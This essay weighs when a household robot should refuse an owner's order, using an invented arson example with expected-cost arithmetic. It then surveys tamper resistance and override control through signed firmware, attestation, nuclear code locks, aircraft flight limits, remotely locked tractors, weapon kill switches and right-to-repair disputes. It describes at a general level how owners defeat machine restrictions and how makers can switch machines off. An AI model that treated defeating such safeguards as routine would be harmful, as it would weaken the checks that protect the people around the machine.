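Suppose an owner tells a household robot to carry a can of petrol to the back door. The owner may want to fill a lawnmower or burn down the house next door, and the robot's movements are the same in both cases.

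Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such order in a million is part of an arson, the fire would do $1 million of damage, and a wrongful refusal wastes $10 worth of the owner's time. Under the decision rule for weighing the two errors, the robot should refuse only if the chance of arson is above about 1 in 100,000. The chance here is about a tenth of that, so the robot should carry the can.

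The owner then gives two more orders, each with an ordinary explanation.

| Order | Likely reason | How much likelier the order is from an arsonist |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the old newspapers." | Recycling | 4 times |
| "Fetch the lighter from the kitchen." | Candles | 5 times |

Either order, combined with the petrol, raises the chance of arson to no more than 5 in a million, so the robot should still obey. Both orders together raise it to about 20 in a million, which is above the threshold. A robot that judges each order separately will help with the whole plan, while one that remembers the earlier orders might stop.

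Multiplying the clues in this way overstates the danger. It assumes that when the owner is innocent the clues are unrelated, but somebody lighting a barbecue would want both newspapers and a lighter. Even if the figure were right, 49,999 of every 50,000 refusals at that point would be wrong. The robot would do better to ask what the petrol is for. An honest owner can answer in a few seconds, and the question might make somebody acting in anger pause, though a determined arsonist will lie.

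The robot's refusal may also prevent very little, because an able-bodied owner can carry the can to the door without it. If 99 out of 100 would-be arsonists did so after a refusal, refusing would prevent only $10,000 of expected damage per arsonist, and the robot should refuse only when the chance of arson was above about 1 in 1,000. The chance is far lower than that for all three orders. Refusal matters more when the robot gives people an ability they lack, such as lifting a heavy load, working inside somebody else's building, or acting while its owner is in another city and so has an alibi.

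More context would help the robot distinguish the gardener from the arsonist, but most of it is private.

| What the robot would need to know | How it would help | What it would cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the can | Separates petrol from water | Very little, if the robot only reads the label |
| The day's earlier orders | Connects the steps of a plan | A record of what the household does |
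| What is happening outside the back door | Shows a lawnmower or a pile of paper | Video of guests and neighbours |
| What the owner has said to other people | Might reveal a threat | Constant listening at home |
| Police and court records | Might reveal a feud or an earlier arson | Sensitive records about the owner and others |

The facts that are easiest for a robot to gather are the least useful for judging what an order is for. Petrol by a back door, for example, is nearly always innocent. Listening to conversations would help most, but few people would want a robot that monitors every family argument for signs of crime. A designer could reduce the intrusion by keeping the record of orders inside the robot and deleting it after a day, but an arsonist who spread the preparations over a week would then escape notice.

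A plan can also be split between machines and people. The owner could ask the robot for the petrol, carry the lighter personally and have a delivery company bring the paper. No single machine would then have enough information to recognise the plan, however well it reasoned. To detect it, the robot's maker and the delivery company would have to pool their customer records, including those of millions of people who wanted petrol only for a lawnmower.

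## Tamper resistance and control of the override

An owner who is tired of a robot's refusals can try to remove the restriction that causes them. Engineers can make this harder by tying the restriction to the machine's hardware. The same methods can let the maker, or a government that pressures the maker, switch the machine off.

### What hardware adds

Signed start-up code keeps a machine from running software its maker hasn't approved. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each version of the software. When the machine starts, a small program in read-only memory uses the signature to check that the software is unaltered before loading it. An owner therefore can't simply install a version with the refusals deleted. But approved software can still make mistakes or act on a false sensor reading, and whoever holds the secret key can approve any software.

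A protected chip stores keys and uses them internally, so the keys never leave it. Bank cards and phones contain such chips, and some chips erase their keys when they detect an attempt to open the chip. If every robot has its own key, a laboratory that extracts one cannot use it to unlock the others. However, the chip only outputs a yes or a no, and another part of the machine has to act on it.

Remote attestation lets a distant server check which software a machine is running. The server sends a random number. A chip in the machine combines it with a digital fingerprint of the software, recorded at start-up, and signs the result. Because the number is new each time, an earlier reply can't be reused. The server can then deny maps or flight permission to a modified machine. Denial has no effect on a machine that needs nothing from the server, and attestation shows which software started, not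 what the robot is doing.

Designers can also build the restriction into a part the machine needs. In a robot, the chip that checks permission could also time the current to the motors, so the robot couldn't move without it. An owner who wanted to remove the restriction would have to find a replacement for the chip rather than just take it out. But a fault in the restriction then disables the whole machine, and the design makes legitimate repairs as difficult as tampering.

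Bringsjord and colleagues propose building a machine's ethics into unchangeable hardware. Correcting a mistake in those ethics would then require replacing the part in every machine.

### Three adversaries

Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, acknowledged in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that hackers often regard physical possession of a device as "game over". He suggested asking how much time and effort a lock takes to break, which depends on the attacker, rather than whether anyone can break it.

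| Adversary | Resources | What tamper resistance can do |
|---|---|---|
| A child or a thief | Minutes and few tools | Stop most attempts |
| An owner | Months, a workshop and advice from other owners | Raise the cost, until somebody shares a method that works |
| A maker or a state | The keys | Nothing, because the machine accepts their commands as genuine |

New Jersey's criteria for smart guns deal only with misuse by a child or a thief. The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission attached no test, time limit or level of skill to the phrases "reasonably resistant" and "readily deactivated". The first phrase concerns only unauthorised users, so it doesn't normally apply to the owner. A lock that takes its owner three months of evenings to defeat has not been "readily deactivated". The criteria also call for an "irremovable" lock, but somebody with a workshop can remove any part. None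 of the criteria covers a maker that keeps a way to unlock or disable every gun it sells.

This gap matters less for guns than it would for robots. The owner of a smart gun can already fire it and gains little by removing the lock. A robot that refuses harmful orders is meant to restrain its owner, who has the most time to try to defeat the refusal.

A better standard would specify the kind of attacker a machine must resist. Testing laboratories do this for safes. A TL-30 rating means that testers with common hand and power tools failed to get in during 30 minutes of work. Sandia similarly required a police gun's lock to hold out for more than a minute.

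### The code locks on nuclear weapons

The most ambitious use restriction in service is probably the permissive action link, a lock that keeps an American nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. It is meant to protect weapons in transit and storage, according to War on the Rocks. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those it guards against, but says the original worry was America's allies. Around 1960, inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft on the runway carrying fully operational American bombs, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

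In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory chose to work on a weapon that would become useless if anybody tampered with its lock, rather than try to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that such a weapon was possible. In later models, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock permanently disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

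Three conditions make this design practical, and consumer robots meet none of them:

- The weapons have one owner, the US government, which wants the lock to work. Robots would have millions of owners, some of whom would want the lock gone.
- There are few units. The United States had about 31,000 warheads at its peak and could track each one. Anybody could buy a household robot to practise on.
- Guards watch the weapons, so an intruder has little time. A robot's owner can work on it undisturbed in a garage.

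The government can also tolerate a false alarm that disables a weapon, because it has other weapons and a factory to repair the disabled one. But a family would lose an expensive robot if their toddler pressed the wrong buttons ten times.

Even under these conditions, users resisted the locks. The military opposed them until it saw that it could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. In 1974, the defence secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no lock, and fitting them all took two more years. At missile silos in the United States, the secret code was reportedly set to eight zeros. The navy's submarines did without the locks for decades, partly because a submarine may be unable to receive a code. The navy relied instead on procedures that require most of the crew to take part in a launch.

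### Unrestricted machines

Strengthening a lock stops helping once breaking it costs more than getting a machine without one. If defeating the lock on a new drone costs $5,000 and an older model that never had one costs $800, a misuser will buy the older drone. A stronger lock still helps against someone who needs a particular machine immediately, such as a suspect wrestling for an officer's pistol.

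A restricted drone is especially easy to replace with an unrestricted one. Hobbyists build drones from a frame, motors and a flight controller running open-source software, so the builder decides whether to include a geofence. Someone who wants an unrestricted robot arm could likewise keep the metalwork and replace the electronics. Zittrain favours kill switches for tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft missiles, but thinks they would make less difference to small arms because so many already exist.

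People with no wish to misuse a machine may also avoid a restricted one. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* links to a report of booming demand for a new tractor without advanced electronics. If ordinary buyers support a market for unrestricted machines, people who intend to misuse them can buy them there too.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether a computer should ever be able to override the pilot. Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has built hard limits into the computers that pass a pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) explains that in normal operation, the limits prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking too steeply or overstressing the structure. They keep working after any single system failure, but several failures at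 once can disable some or all of them.

Boeing (2000) holds that pilots, not computers, should have final authority. Its 777 has soft limits. As the pilot approaches one, warnings sound and the controls become harder to move, but a pilot who uses more force can exceed it. A protected switch also gives the pilot direct control.

The dispute over letting pilots exceed an aircraft's limits centres on emergencies. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999) reports that Airbus pilots can't exceed 2.5 G (2.5 times normal gravity), although the structure should withstand about 3.8 G. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for a pilots' union, wanted a button that would allow an extra half G with each press. Supporters of soft limits, which pilots can override, point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about six miles in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 G while recovering,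 which tore pieces off the tail, but they landed safely.

John Lauber, an Airbus safety official, replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and never entered the dive. He added that another half G could turn the start of a stall into a full stall, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use such a button. If an Airbus pilot sees a mountain ahead and pulls the stick fully back, the computer finds the best climb angle and applies full thrust. Lauber argued that this loses less height than flying by hand, and that a difference of a hundred feet can decide whether people survive.

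Accident figures don't settle whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus says loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generations of aircraft with flight-envelope protection, but it counts Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among those aircraft. Newer aircraft are also better in other ways, which may explain part of the fall.

Hard limits can also cause harm when the computer is wrong. In 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings to the flight computers, which pitched the aircraft down at 37,000 feet. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, says at least 110 passengers were injured. It was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, and Airbus redesigned the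 software. Few robot makers could show a record that good before giving their software final control.

Both approaches assume that the pilot wants to land safely. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The hard limits did not prevent this because a steady descent broke none of them. The cockpit door had been strengthened against hijackers, and its designers had trusted the person inside to overrule the emergency code, so the captain couldn't get back in.

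A soft limit, which the owner can override by pressing harder or confirming the order, suits a robot whose owner is likely to make mistakes. The extra step gives the owner a chance to notice the danger, and an owner who was right to give the order can still go ahead. A soft limit offers little protection against deliberate misuse, except that the owner can't later claim the misuse was an accident.

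### The tractors from Melitopol

Remote control lets an owner stop a machine after losing it. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. The dealership could track the journey by GPS.

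The account relies largely on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but DW reported that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said its stolen machines had been locked. Locking the machines did not get them back. The contact said the thieves had found consultants to try to bypass the lock and could still sell the harvesters for parts.

In *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, a post on his blog Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow warns that what happened to the looters could happen to farmers anywhere. In *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns*, he calls Deere's security "dismal" and says moderately skilled hackers might be able to use the shut-off. He infers this from the company's record rather than from a demonstrated attack. Still, somebody who controlled the shut-off could stop thousands of tractors during a harvest, while a thief has to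 steal them one at a time.

### Kill switches for weapons

Zittrain had proposed a similar lock for weapons in 2014, after the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment. In his Scientific American article *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, he suggested that tanks and missiles stop working on a set date unless they received a coded renewal from a satellite. He argued that the worst a hacker could then do was keep a weapon running past its date.

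That is true of a hacker who forges the signal, but an enemy who jams it for long enough would disable the rightful army's weapons. Commenters on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) raised related objections. One thought that giving hackers a new way to attack was more dangerous than letting equipment be captured, since troops are supposed to destroy it anyway. Another noted that GPS jammers are cheap, which is a problem for missiles designed to work in only one country.

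A shorter renewal period reduces one of these dangers but increases the other. Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* suggests renewing a tank's authorization every six months or so. ISIS used captured weapons to take the Mosul Dam about two months after it took Mosul. If expiry dates had been spread evenly over six months, only about a third of the captured vehicles would have stopped by then. Monthly renewal would have stopped them all, but it would also have stopped the tanks of any friendly unit that lost contact for a month.

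Zittrain acknowledged that kill switches might encourage governments to supply more weapons, which would leave the world worse off if the switches were easy to bypass. Buyers might also choose other suppliers. The Slashdot post repeats a story that Britain obtained codes from France to disable Argentina's French-made Exocet missiles during the Falklands War. The story gives arms buyers a reason to worry about hidden switches, whether or not it is true.

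### Who should hold the override

An override can let somebody use a machine that is refusing, or stop one that is working. Each possible holder has a different weakness.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| User | Can act at once in an emergency | May be the person misusing the machine |
| Maker | Knows the machine and can check a request | Has commercial interests, and may be hacked or go bankrupt |
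| Court | Can hear both sides | May take days |
| State | Can act for people the machine endangers | May shut off its opponents' machines |

In Zittrain's simplest version, the army that received the weapons would control the switch. A more radical version left control with the supplying country, which would make a weapon a service rather than a product. His third option was to give control to the United Nations Security Council, where a veto would usually block any shut-off, though perhaps not one aimed at a group that every member opposed.

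Who should hold the override depends on how quickly the decision must be made. A court could approve permanently disabling a stolen robot, but it would be too slow to help a driver fleeing a fire. DJI held the override for its strictest zones, and even a reply within an hour was too slow for some pilots. Allowing users a limited number of emergency overrides, as Washington state plans to do for speeders, lets them act quickly without giving them full control.

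Designers can also split control of the override, as in some nuclear locks, where two people each know half the code. As an invented example, suppose each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt and is unreachable 5% of the times someone needs an override.

| Who must agree | Chance that corrupt holders can act | Chance that a needed override fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two holders | 0.01% | 9.75% |
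| Any two of three holders | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three keys is better in both respects than relying on one. But the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. A government that can pressure the maker, the court and the regulator in effect holds all three keys. Splitting the key also wouldn't have helped the Ukrainian soldiers who couldn't find out who had set Starshield's speed limit.

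### The dispute over repair

A maker can also use a restriction to protect its own business. Modern tractors have an immobiliser that shuts down most of the machine's functions when certain safety or emissions systems detect a fault. *Deere in the Headlights* (2021), published by Maryland PIRG Foundation, which campaigns for repair rights, says farmers can wait hours to weeks for a dealer with the necessary software, and a crop may spoil in that time.

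John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* says the company supports repair but not changes to the built-in software, because they can affect safety, emissions and data security. Those concerns are reasonable, since an altered tractor can injure a worker or pollute a neighbour's air. But the US government accused Deere of keeping its full repair software for its dealers, and Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* says the complaint cited internal documents that treated repair restrictions as a way to sell more parts. With no lawful override, some American farmers turned to pirated Ukrainian versions of the software, DW reports.

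Deere settled with five states and the FTC, the federal competition regulator, in July 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. For ten years it must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) lists "disabling and resetting any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" for repairs among these resources. The order also includes checks on who is using the repair tool and whether they may work on a given machine, and Deere may require an independent mechanic to have the owner's consent.

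Those checks make repair compatible with protection against thieves, because they let only the owner open the lock. They don't help when the restriction is meant to stop the owner. An earlier agreement between Deere and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' group, tried to address this by barring changes that disable safety features or emissions controls, according to Troutman. A robot maker could offer a repair tool that can replace any part but always reinstalls the approved restriction. An honest owner could then fix a false refusal without waiting for the maker. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* reports that thirteen US states had repair laws by July 2026. Makers of restricted machines will therefore increasingly need an arrangement like this.

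### Connected and offline locks

An offline lock, like the one on Biofire's pistol, prevents anyone from shutting the machine off remotely. It also prevents anyone from remotely revoking a stolen machine's permission to operate. A flaw discovered after the sale stays in each machine until its owner connects it for an update or sends it back, whereas a connected robot could receive the fix overnight.

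A promise to leave out a kill switch means little if the machine accepts automatic updates, since the maker can add one in the next update. A network connection also gives the maker more control over repair. iFixit, which sells repair tools, reports in *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair* that after carmakers agreed to share repair information, they moved access to wireless links and cut out local mechanics. Voters closed that loophole by a 75% majority in 2020. The order against Deere requires it to let owners reprogram machines offline by the end of 2026.

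A robot could instead install an update only after its owner presses a button on the machine. The maker could also publish a fingerprint of every update, so that outsiders could tell if one customer received a different version. The owner could then refuse an update that contained a hidden shut-off, but could also refuse one that closed a gap in the restriction. If the restriction was meant to stop the owner, the maker would have to set a date after which the robot would no longer do its riskier tasks without the update. Owners with poor internet connections would be the first to lose those tasks.
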